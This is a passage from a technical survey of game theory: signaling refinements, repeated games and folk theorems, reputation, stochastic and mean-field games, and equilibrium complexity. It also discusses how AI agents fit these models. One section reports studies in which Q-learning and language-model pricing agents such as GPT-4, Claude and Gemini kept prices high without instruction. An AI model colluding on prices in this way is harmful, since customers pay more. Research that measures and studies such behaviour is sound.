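In another equilibrium, both types eat quiche and the bully would fight anyone who ordered beer. The weak type gets 3 and the strong type gets 2. The strong type would prefer beer but expects a fight for ordering it. This equilibrium holds only if the bully believes that a beer drinker is probably weak. Nobody orders beer, so the bully never sees evidence against this belief. It is also a sequential equilibrium, because weak strangers might tremble towards beer more often than strong ones.

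Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion rules out the quiche equilibrium. For each unexpected action, the criterion excludes every type that would do worse than in equilibrium however the other player responded. The equilibrium fails if some remaining type would gain from the action once the other player believes that only the remaining types could have taken it. A weak stranger gets 3 in the quiche equilibrium and at most 2 from ordering beer, so the bully should conclude that a beer drinker is strong and leave him alone. A strong stranger then gets 3 from beer instead of 2 from quiche, so the equilibrium fails. The beer equilibrium survives because only a weak stranger could gain from ordering quiche, so the bully should fight anyone who orders it.

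The criterion treats an unexpected action as a deliberate message from a player who understands the equilibrium, while trembling-hand perfection treats it as an accident. An analyst needs evidence beyond the payoffs to tell which account fits the players.

### Slips and binding threats in artificial agents

Because language models usually randomize, they occasionally make an unlikely move. These moves resemble Selten's trembles, except that his are independent and have vanishingly small probability. A model's next output depends on what it has already written, so one odd move can make another more likely. Copies of a model may also share the same mistakes. If a developer reduces the randomness, the errors that remain are systematic and therefore good evidence of what the agent will do next, so Binmore's objection applies fully. Trembling-hand perfection suits an agent whose errors have been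 measured and found to be rare and unrelated. Sequential equilibrium is a weaker requirement, since it uses trembles only to restrict players' beliefs.

UK AISI suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow for AIs that can credibly signal commitment, for example by sharing some of their code. If the incumbent in the original entry game is a program that provably fights every entrant, the entrant stays out and the incumbent gets 5 instead of 2. Subgame perfection rules out this threat only because the game tree lets the incumbent choose freely after entry. If the analyst adds an earlier move where the incumbent decides whether to install the program, the incumbent installs it under backward induction.

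It is hard to know which commitments belong in the game tree. An entrant that can bind itself first will commit to entering, and the incumbent then does best to share the market. If both commit without seeing the other's commitment, they may end up in a price war that pays them nothing. A published program is also weak evidence of commitment unless the entrant can verify that the incumbent is running it and that nobody will override it. If the incumbent's owner can replace the program after entry, the owner decides how to respond, and will prefer sharing, which pays 2, to fighting, which pays 0.

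## Repeated games, reputation and pricing algorithms

Backward induction rules out cooperation in 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players know which round is the last. If they never know which round is the last, a player who defects always risks losing the other's cooperation in later rounds.

### The discounted repeated game

In a discounted repeated game, the same players play one game, the stage game, in rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and see all past moves before choosing again. Player i's payoff is

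(1 − δ) Σₜ δᵗ uᵢ(aᵗ),

where aᵗ lists the actions in round t and δ is the discount factor. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the sum into an average, so getting 3 in every round is worth 3. The discount factor can stand for impatience or for the probability that another round follows.

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma use a grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting forever after. Each gets 3. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 from then on, so cooperating is a best response if

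3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat is credible because defecting forever is a best response to a player who will defect forever. The strategies therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving, but its threat to retaliate is less credible. Two players who use it are in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. But if one defects by mistake and the other retaliates as the rule requires, the retaliator's payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, starting with 5, which is worth 5/(1 + δ). When δ is above 2/3, that is less than the 3 it would get by ignoring the mistake.

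A temporary punishment can be enough to deter defection. With δ at 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection reduce a defector's discounted payoff by 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42, more than the 2 it gained. One round reduces it by only 1.8, which is too little to deter defection.

### The folk theorems

How much can threats sustain? The limit is each player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

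min over α₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ),

where α₋ᵢ stands for the others' mixed strategies. No equilibrium of the repeated game gives a player less than this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. It can be lower than any equilibrium payoff of the stage game. In the safety game from the section on zero-sum games, the only equilibrium gives the row player 52, but the column player can hold it to 50 by always playing right.

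Call a list of payoffs, one per player, feasible if it is a weighted average of the stage game's cells. Game theorists knew that repetition could sustain many such lists before anyone published a proof, hence the name "folk theorem". Two versions matter most:

- James Friedman (1971): take any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. If δ is close enough to 1, a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players those payoffs.
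- Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986): with two players, the same holds for any feasible payoffs strictly above both players' minmax payoffs. With n players, it holds if the set of such payoffs has dimension n.

Friedman's proof uses a grim trigger that reverts to the stage-game equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin needed harsher punishments, which can hurt the punishers too, so their construction rewards players for carrying them out:

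1. Play the actions that give the target payoffs.
2. If player i deviates, the others hold i to its minmax payoff for enough rounds to cancel the gain.
3. Afterwards, move to a path on which i gets less than its target and every punisher gets a little more than it would have got on the path that follows its own punishment.
4. If anyone deviates during steps 2 or 3, start again at step 2 with that player as the target.

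The dimension condition makes step 3 possible because it allows one player's reward to vary separately from the others'. Fudenberg and Maskin gave an example in which the condition fails. Three players each pick heads or tails, and all get 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different sides. However the three randomize, though, at least two of them put probability 1/2 or more on the same side, so the third can get at least 1/4 in the current round by choosing that side. Since all three always get the same payoff, two players can't be rewarded for punishing the third without rewarding the third as well, and no subgame perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4.

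### When players can't see every move

Suppose the players never see each other's moves, or the payoffs that would reveal them. Instead, they hear a public alarm, which sounds with probability 0.9 if anyone has defected and 0.1 if both cooperated. With δ at 0.9, players who defect forever after the first alarm average 2.05, because a false alarm eventually ends their cooperation. More patient players do worse, averaging 1.18 at δ = 0.99. If players instead defect for only two rounds after an alarm and then cooperate again, they average 2.71 at δ = 0.9, and the punishment still deters defection.

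Edward Green and Robert Porter applied this idea to cartels in 1984. In their model, firms see only the market price and start a price war when it falls, even though in equilibrium they all know that weak demand caused the fall. If they didn't start price wars, firms would profit from cheating. In 1994, Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin proved a folk theorem for games with public signals that let players tell statistically who deviated. Games with private signals are harder to analyze, since players may disagree about whether a punishment is under way.

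### What the folk theorems leave open

The theorems permit bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the row player always cooperates while the column player defects in 60% of rounds. Their average payoffs are 1.2 and 4.2, respectively. Both exceed the mutual-defection payoff of 1, so patient players can sustain this exploitation with the same grim trigger that sustains mutual cooperation. They can also sustain mutual defection in every round. Even cooperation between players can be bad for others, as in a cartel.

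The theorems don't determine which of these outcomes will occur, either. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, describe repeated-game theory as explaining which outcomes players can sustain, not which one a particular adaptive process will reach.

### Reputation

Even when players know which round is last, a small doubt about what kind of opponent they face can restore cooperation. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed this in 1982 for a player who might be committed to tit-for-tat. The mechanism is easiest to see with a grim trigger. In this example, T rounds remain and Ann thinks there is a 1% chance that Bob is committed to a grim trigger.

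1. If Ann defects now, she gets at most 5 and then 1 per round, a total of T + 4. A committed Bob never forgives her, and an ordinary Bob will defect too.
2. If she cooperates until Bob defects, she gets 3T from a committed Bob. At worst, an ordinary Bob defects at once and she gets 0 and then 1 per round, a total of T − 1. Her expected total is at least 0.01 × 3T + 0.99 × (T − 1).
3. The second total is larger when T is at least 250, so she cooperates.
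4. An ordinary Bob knows this. By defecting early he would gain 2 once and lose 2 in each of many later rounds, so he cooperates too, and Ann never learns which kind he is.

In a game of 10,000 rounds, they therefore cooperate for all but about the last 250. Kreps and colleagues also proved that the number of rounds with a defection has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length. But the result depends on which commitment people suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that a suitably chosen small doubt can support almost any outcome the folk theorem allows.

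In 1989, Fudenberg and Levine derived a sharper prediction for a patient player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows the history. Suppose entrants facing the chain store from the previous section think there is a 1% chance that it always fights. An entrant gets 2 if the store shares, 0 if it fights and 1 by staying out, so it enters only if it thinks the store will fight with probability at most 1/2. If the store then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it always fights. After six fights that probability is at least 64%, so nobody else enters.

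An ordinary store can imitate a committed one, so every Nash equilibrium must give it at least what imitation would. With 20 towns, that is 14 × 5 = 70, compared with 40 from always sharing. In a game without end, the bound is 5δ⁶, which is 4.71 at δ = 0.99. In general, the patient player gets at least

(1 − δᵏ) × its worst payoff + δᵏ × its payoff from the best commitment to a single action,

where k depends on how likely the commitment seemed at first but not on δ. The bound can fail against a long-lived opponent, who may put up with losses today to influence later rounds.

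### Copies, updates and new names

These arguments assume that one lasting player makes all the moves, that opponents can see its record, and that it receives the later benefits of fighting at a short-term loss. Each of these assumptions can fail for artificial agents.

If an agent can take a new name without penalty and strangers trust newcomers, it can defect against each partner and get a payoff of 5 every round. Cooperating is worthwhile only if each new name reduces the agent's payoff by at least 2, or if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have built a record.

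Copies have the opposite effect, because they can build a record together. Six copies of a store's pricing agent could fight six entrants in one afternoon. But the record is evidence about their shared weights, and a copy with different instructions may behave differently. If each copy serves a different owner, each owner would prefer that the others pay for the fights.

An agent's past behavior is a weaker guide to its future behavior if the agent may have been updated. Suppose that before each town there is a 20% chance that the developer has replaced the agent with a new one, which has a 1% chance of being committed. A belief of 64% that the agent is committed falls to 51% after one town with no entry and 41% after two, so entrants may return. In many cases reputation is better attached to the operator than to the model, since a company keeps its name and its profits when it changes software.

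### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Pricing is the main test of this theory on artificial agents. In the usual experiment, each seller posts a price every round and customers usually buy the cheaper product. Researchers measure the result by the profit gain, which is 0 at the one-round Nash equilibrium and 1 when the sellers earn as much in total as a monopolist would.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each of two sellers remembered the last pair of prices and kept a table with an estimated value for each of 15 prices it could charge next. After every round it updated one entry:

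new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation).

Each seller usually charged the price with the highest value but sometimes experimented, though less often over time. Nobody told the sellers to collude, and they couldn't communicate. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

Economists call high prices collusion only if sellers sustain them by rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, so that undercutting is unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues found such strategies, in which a price cut led to a limited period of punishment and then a gradual return to high prices. Sellers without memory, who can't punish, made only modest gains. When δ fell to 0.35, just below the roughly 0.4 needed for a grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price, the gain dropped from over 80% to 16%. It then rose slightly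 as δ fell further, which the theory doesn't predict.

In the setting studied most closely, both sellers ended up playing best responses to each other in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2%. The sellers very rarely reached a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Other researchers think that many such results are failures to learn. In a 2008 study of Q-learners that set quantities, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that learners without memory or foresight, which had no way to punish rivals, restricted output even more than learners with both. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reviews work that traces high prices to too little experimentation, or to identical algorithms that experiment in step and so never discover what undercutting would earn. The distinction matters because a firm has reason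 to replace an algorithm that misses easy profits, but not one that plays a best response.

Both explanations can be right for different algorithms, and Q-learning may not be typical. With settings in the middle of Calvano and colleagues' range, it took about 850,000 rounds to settle. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also notes that there is no evidence sellers use it widely. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller makes every sale. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had competitive prices. UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has rarely tried, kept prices near the ceiling when it played itself.

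### High prices without threats

Even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explained to a general audience. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that this can happen without an explicit threat or a failure to optimize. One seller deploys a no-regret algorithm (see the section on correlated equilibrium), and the other then draws its prices from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on what the first seller does.

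Suppose production is free, a customer will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The second seller charges 1 in 37% of the rounds and otherwise randomizes over lower prices, so that its price is above p with probability 0.37/p for any p from 0.37 up to 1. The first seller then earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 at any price in that range. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice, and it learns to charge that. The first seller makes the sale whenever the second charges 1. The second seller makes the sale in all other rounds, at lower prices, and also averages 0.37. Customers pay 0.74 on average, though competition would have brought the price close to zero.

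The second seller gains from commitment, like the leader in a Stackelberg game. In a round when it charges 1, it would earn more by undercutting, but if it always undercut, the learner would lower its price too. That response could be called an implicit threat, but any no-regret algorithm adjusts this way, so banning such threats would mean banning some very ordinary algorithms. If the first seller's algorithm has no swap regret, neither seller can gain by switching to another algorithm.

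*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses regulation that would require sellers to use algorithms from families that provably reach competitive prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result implies that such a rule must bind every seller, because prices become competitive if both sellers have no swap regret but can stay high if only one does. Faster repricing can have a similar effect to commitment. In the model of *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, all firms can get higher prices when one of them adopts software that lets it reprice faster than its rivals.

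### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) couldn't observe which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of each station's pricing, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it responded to rivals (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changed abruptly within four weeks, which was true of about 20% of stations.

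Stations that adopt pricing algorithms may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the study predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's stations had adopted. It estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

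This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations predict demand. After adoption, stations in those markets were also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Either punishment or a simple price-matching rule could explain this behavior. The study had no direct data on the software or on whether competing stations used the same product.

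### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds, and ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Each copy saw the last 100 rounds and its own notes, and was told to maximize long-run profit. Both prompts led to prices above the one-round equilibrium. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit brought total profits close to the monopoly level. The other, which mentioned that lower prices sell more, led to lower prices than the first.

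Fish and colleagues tested whether reasoning about price wars kept prices up. They returned to earlier points in these runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised its next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. Such reasoning therefore affects the models' prices, though price wars appeared in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans.

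The evidence that the models punish price cuts is weaker. With the more profitable prompt, a rival's 10-cent price cut predicted a cut of only about 1 cent in the next round. Asking the models to prefer earlier profits, which should make collusion harder, left prices almost unchanged. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 reached a profit gain of about 43% in the same market.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models from four companies with reasoning set to the minimum. Each of 11 combinations of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The one-round equilibrium price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

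| Models in the market | Average profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| All four | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned little because they mostly drifted to prices that drove customers away, not because they competed. Mixing different models in one market had no consistent effect. Markets that included Gemini, which always opened at 3.00, tended to settle at higher prices than markets made up only of the models it was paired with. With only 20 runs per combination, the evidence for any single effect of mixing is weak.

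Lee's results don't fit well with the idea that punishment keeps prices high. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, DeepSeek charged about six cents less and earned more, and Gemini allowed it. If all sellers were charging the monopoly price, one that cut its price to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 until the others responded. The sellers seem to have passed up this gain, though Lee's count includes undercuts as small as one cent, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a large one. No theory of rational collusion predicts the outcome of four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, in which prices froze at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned in the one-round equilibrium.

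Sellers can also avoid competing on price by dividing products among themselves, as language models did in the quantity-setting game of *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

Whether language models keep prices high depends heavily on how a firm sets them up. Bichler and colleagues found that models which chose a price every round, after seeing the full history of rivals' prices, kept prices high even when the cheaper seller made every sale. Models that saw only a summary of their own profits, and chose a distribution of prices every 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices when they played against each other. An auditor who examined only the model and its prompt could miss that difference.

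## Games with changing states and very large populations

The players in a repeated game face the same payoff table every round. In many other games, though, the players' moves change the payoffs in later rounds. A fleet that overfishes this year, for example, leaves less to catch next year. According to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019), Lloyd Shapley published the first general model of such games in 1953.

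### States, rewards and transitions

Besides its players, a stochastic game (or Markov game) has the following parts:

- a set of states, with a list of the actions available to each player in each state;
- a reward rᵢ(s, a) for each player i, for every state s and joint action a;
- a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′;
- a discount factor δ.

In each round the players see the state, act at the same time and collect their rewards, and the game moves to the next state. Player i's payoff is the expected value of Σₜ δᵗ rᵢ(sᵗ, aᵗ). With only one state, this is the repeated game of the previous section, apart from the scaling factor 1 − δ. With only one player, the game is a Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent in reinforcement learning.

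### Shapley's value iteration

Shapley solved the zero-sum case. Suppose the guard and the attacker from the section on zero-sum games meet every night, with δ = 1/2. When the store is full, the targets are worth 4 and 1. If the attacker gets the first target, the store is depleted the next night and each target is worth 1. The owner restocks it before the following night. F and D are the guard's expected discounted losses starting from a full and a depleted store, respectively.

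In the depleted state the guard protects each target half the time, loses 1/2 on average, and faces a full store the next night, so

D = 1/2 + F/2.

In the full state, losing the first target costs 4 but also replaces tomorrow's F with D. The total cost is c = 4 + (D − F)/2. The guard makes the attacker's two options equally good by protecting the first target with probability c/(c + 1), so

F = F/2 + c/(c + 1).

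Each loss depends on the other, so the guard can't calculate either one directly from its own equation. Value iteration starts with a guess, such as zero for both, substitutes it into the right-hand sides, and repeats with the results.

| Step | F (full) | D (depleted) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.194 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 1.391 | 1.097 |
| Limit | 1.588 | 1.294 |

At the limit, the guard protects the first target with probability 0.794, slightly less than the 0.8 in the one-night game, because a theft there leaves less to steal the next night.

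For any zero-sum stochastic game, the step is

new v(s) = val[ r(s, a) + δ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and val is the minimax value of the table in brackets, which has one cell for each joint action a. It converges for a simple reason. If no entry of a zero-sum table changes by more than x, the value can't change by more than x either, since each player's old strategy still guarantees what it did before to within x. Changing the guess by x changes the entries by at most δx. Each step therefore multiplies the distance between any two guesses by δ or less, which makes the rule a contraction. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeating it leads there from any starting guess. In the table above, the larger of the two errors falls from 1.588 to 0.794, 0.394 and 0.197.

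The limit can also be used to find the players' strategies. A player who always uses its security strategy for the current state's table guarantees itself the value of the game, even against an opponent who remembers all past play.

### How fast a computer can find the value

Value iteration becomes slow when δ is close to 1. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) explains that the standard bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). A discount factor of 1 − 2⁻³⁰ takes only a line to write down, but it gives a bound of over a billion steps. Computer scientists would like a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the game's description.

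The best-known test case is the simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon studied in 1992. At each state, either one player or chance moves, and the payoff depends only on the end point that play eventually reaches, which *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) calls the terminal vertex.

 For more than thirty years nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm for these games.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) records that by early October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had produced quasipolynomial-time algorithms for stochastic games and several related kinds. A quasipolynomial running time, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. Soleymani and Farina independently reached quasipolynomial time with a method that works for any contraction of this type. Their method keeps a box that contains the fixed point, with one dimension per state.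 Each step shortens every side by an eighth, so 52 steps shrink the box to a thousandth of its width. The hard part is deciding which end of each side is safe to trim. The algorithm does this by solving problems with half as many dimensions and taking a majority vote over many rough answers.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. This class includes simple stochastic games, so they can also be solved in polynomial time.

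Games with simultaneous moves, like the guard's, however, can have irrational values even when every number in their description is a simple fraction. The exact value of F, for example, is (23 − √393)/2. An algorithm that outputs fractions can only approximate such a value, and Soleymani and Farina's does so in quasipolynomial time. Even a polynomial-time algorithm is of little use for a game like chess, because its running time depends on the number of states, which is huge in chess.

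### General payoffs and Markov perfect equilibrium

Shapley's argument fails when the players' interests are not opposed, because a table may have several equilibria with different payoffs rather than a single value. A tiny change in its entries can remove the best equilibrium. If defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma paid 2.99 instead of 5, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium, paying 3 each. At 3.01, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which pays 1 each. This change of 0.02 lowers the best equilibrium payoff by 2, so the value iteration step is no longer a contraction and the process may never settle. Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman gave examples in 2005 where it cycles.

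An equilibrium still exists. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy depends only on the current state and is a best response from every state, whether or not play ever gets there. If vᵢ(s) is player i's payoff from state s onward, then for every player and state

vᵢ(s) = max over aᵢ of E[ rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + δ vᵢ(s′) ],

where the others draw a₋ᵢ from their equilibrium strategies. Arlington Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has such an equilibrium, using a fixed-point theorem of the kind Nash used.

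Restricting strategies to the current state can rule out cooperation. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has only one state, so its only Markov perfect equilibrium is to defect every time, and the grim trigger is not allowed. But if the analyst defines the state as the last pair of moves, "cooperate if both of us just cooperated, otherwise defect" becomes a Markov strategy, and it sustains cooperation just as the grim trigger does. Each of the Q-learning sellers studied by Calvano and colleagues similarly used the last pair of prices as its state. Economists usually include in the state only what affects future rewards or available actions, such as stocks or factories. That convention may exclude the strategies a software agent uses, because the agent's designer chooses what it remembers.

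### Learning when the others are learning too

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the stochastic game as their standard model of multiple agents in the 1990s, after Littman proposed it in 1994. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, a learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because their behaviour becomes part of the rewards and transition probabilities. If the other players are also learning, those rewards and probabilities drift. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter whose partner hunts stag 90% of the time will correctly learn that hunting stag is worth 3.6. If the partner's rate then falls to 60%, hunting stag is worth 2.4, less than hunting hare, even though the game's payoffs are the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this drift as one of the places where the analogy between games and single-agent learning fails. The usual convergence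 proof for Q-learning assumes that the drift does not happen.

One early remedy was to learn about the game instead of the opponent. In Nash-Q, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman introduced in 1998, each player keeps an estimate of every player's long-run payoff for every joint action. After each round it treats its estimates for the new state as a payoff table, finds a Nash equilibrium of that table, and updates as if everyone will play it:

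new Qᵢ(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ(s, a) + α × [rᵢ + δ × i's equilibrium payoff at s′].

Nash-Q requires each player to see the others' rewards and all players to pick the same equilibrium. Its convergence proof also requires every payoff table that arises during learning to have a special kind of equilibrium, such as one that gives every player its highest payoff in the table. Few games meet that condition, and Nash-Q is now mainly of historical interest.

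Coarse correlated equilibria are much easier to learn. In games with a fixed number of rounds, one can start with the last round, which is a one-shot game, find a coarse correlated equilibrium of it, add the resulting payoffs to the table for the round before, and repeat. V-learning, an algorithm that Chi Jin and colleagues published in 2021, does this from experience. Each player runs a no-regret rule at every state and sees only its own actions and rewards. The amount of play the algorithm needs grows with the largest number of actions any one player has, rather than with the number of joint actions, which is ten billion for ten players with ten actions each.

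The resulting plan depends on more than the current state, and this dependence is essential. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that finding even a rough coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium; see the next section) if the equilibrium must be stationary, meaning that it prescribes the same behaviour whenever a state recurs. This holds even for two players who take turns. When only one player moves in each state, a stationary plan leaves nothing to correlate, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a stationary Nash equilibrium. The difficulty disappears if the plan may change from round to round. With δ at 0.9, everything after round 44 carries less than 1% of the total weight, so players can ignore those later rounds and work backward from round 44.

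These guarantees cover agents that can keep a separate record for each state, which agents built on neural networks can't do. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside problems small enough for such records. It can also settle on a poor strategy without any sign that something is wrong.

### Mean-field games

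Stochastic games become unmanageable with many players. A thousand drivers who can each be in one of two districts have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states. Around 2006, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and separately Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, proposed replacing the other players with their distribution. In a mean-field game, each player is too small to affect that distribution and responds only to the share of players in each state.

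Let μₜ(x) be the share of players in state x at time t, and let πₜ(a | x) be the probability that a player in state x takes action a. An equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) that satisfies two conditions:

1. Given μ, the strategy π maximizes a player's expected value of Σₜ δᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ, μₜ).
2. Given π, the distribution evolves as μₜ₊₁(x′) = Σ μₜ(x) πₜ(a | x) P(x′ | x, a, μₜ), where the sum runs over x and a.

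Backward induction handles the first condition and a forward simulation handles the second. The obvious method is to alternate between them until nothing changes.

Suppose half of a city's taxi drivers start in the centre and half in the suburbs. The centre pays each driver 10 − 8m a day when a share m of the drivers work there, and the suburbs pay 4. Drivers work for two days, don't discount, and can switch district each morning at a cost of 1. In equilibrium, 68.75% of the drivers work in the centre on both days. The centre then pays 4.5 a day, so a suburban driver who moves on the first morning earns 2 × 4.5 − 1 = 8, the same as by staying in the suburbs. Moving on the second morning would cost 1 and gain only 0.5. Suburban drivers are therefore willing to randomize on the first morning, and if each moves with probability 3/8, the share in the centre is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/8 = 0.6875, which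 is the share they expected.

Alternating between the steps doesn't find this equilibrium. If drivers expect half of them to be in the centre, the payoff there looks like 6 a day, and every suburban driver moves in. If they expect everyone to be there, the payoff looks like 2, and those who start in the centre all leave. If they expect the centre to be empty, everyone wants to be there, and the cycle repeats. Guo, Hu, Xu and Zhang found the same instability when they combined this method with reinforcement learning. To prevent it, they used smoothed strategies, which shift gradually as payoffs change.

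Another fix is to respond to the average of all past forecasts and outcomes. The drivers' average then goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.667, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.667, and approaches 0.6875. Sarah Perrin and colleagues proved in 2020 that a continuous-time version of this averaging converges when the game is monotone, a condition explained below. More recently, Noboru Isobe, Kenshi Abe and Kaito Ariu gave a method for monotone games in which the strategies themselves converge, not just their average.

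### When the equilibrium is unique

Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition says roughly that players dislike crowds. For any two different distributions μ and μ′,

Σₓ [r(x, μ) − r(x, μ′)] × [μ(x) − μ′(x)] < 0.

For the taxi drivers the sum is −8(m − m′)², which is negative whenever m and m′ differ. If the crowd affects only this part of the reward, and not the cost of actions or the transition probabilities, there is at most one equilibrium distribution. If there were two, players in each would do at least as well with their own strategy as with the other equilibrium's strategy. Adding these two inequalities over time would make the sum above at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

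Without monotonicity, the coordination problem from the Stag Hunt returns. If passengers went wherever taxis were plentiful, so that the centre paid 1 + 6m, the game would have one equilibrium with everyone in the centre, another with everyone in the suburbs, and a third in which nobody moves.

### How good the approximation is

Real populations are finite, but under standard conditions, N players who all use the mean-field strategy are in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than an amount of order 1/√N by deviating. The conditions are that the players are interchangeable, their randomness is independent, and rewards and transitions change smoothly with the distribution. In the taxi example, the share of drivers in the centre has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points with 100 drivers and 0.34 with 10,000. The bound can be loose. Pay in this example is linear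 in m, so the fluctuations cancel on average, and one driver among 100 gains only about 0.04 by always staying in the suburbs. The constant in the bound can also be large. Batuhan Yardim, Artur Goldman and Niao He showed in 2024 that small fluctuations can build up over time, so that the number of players needed for a good approximation may grow exponentially with the length of the game.

The assumption that no single player affects the distribution fails when some players are large. A company that owned every taxi would consider how each car in the centre lowers the others' earnings, so it would move cars out until only about 41% were left there, whereas independent drivers move in. Models with one major player and many minor ones can represent a company that owns part of the fleet.

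Shared shocks don't average out either. If rain doubles demand in the centre, it affects every driver at once, so a larger fleet doesn't make the total more predictable. Players then have to respond to a distribution that is itself random, which makes the equilibrium much harder to compute.

Agents built on the same model can create such a shock themselves. Suppose one model drives every taxi, and all its copies make the same "random" choice. With probability 3/8, every suburban car moves in and the centre pays 2 a day. A car that moves and stays there earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, not the 8 that the mean-field calculation promised, however many cars there are. Partial similarity does much of the same damage. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ and each choice has variance σ², the variance of their average is

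σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N],

which never falls below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.1, ten thousand agents average out no better than ten independent ones.

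## How hard equilibria are to compute

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proofs give no practical way to find one. With two players, the hard part is finding which actions each player uses. Once these are known, a linear program finds the probabilities, but two players with 30 actions each have about 10¹⁸ combinations to try. The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 follows a path from one candidate to the next instead of trying every combination, but on some games the path is exponentially long.

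Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, gave strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for finding a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games. Many researchers had expected one. Computer scientists had already found a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs, and therefore for zero-sum games, about half a century after von Neumann's minimax theorem.

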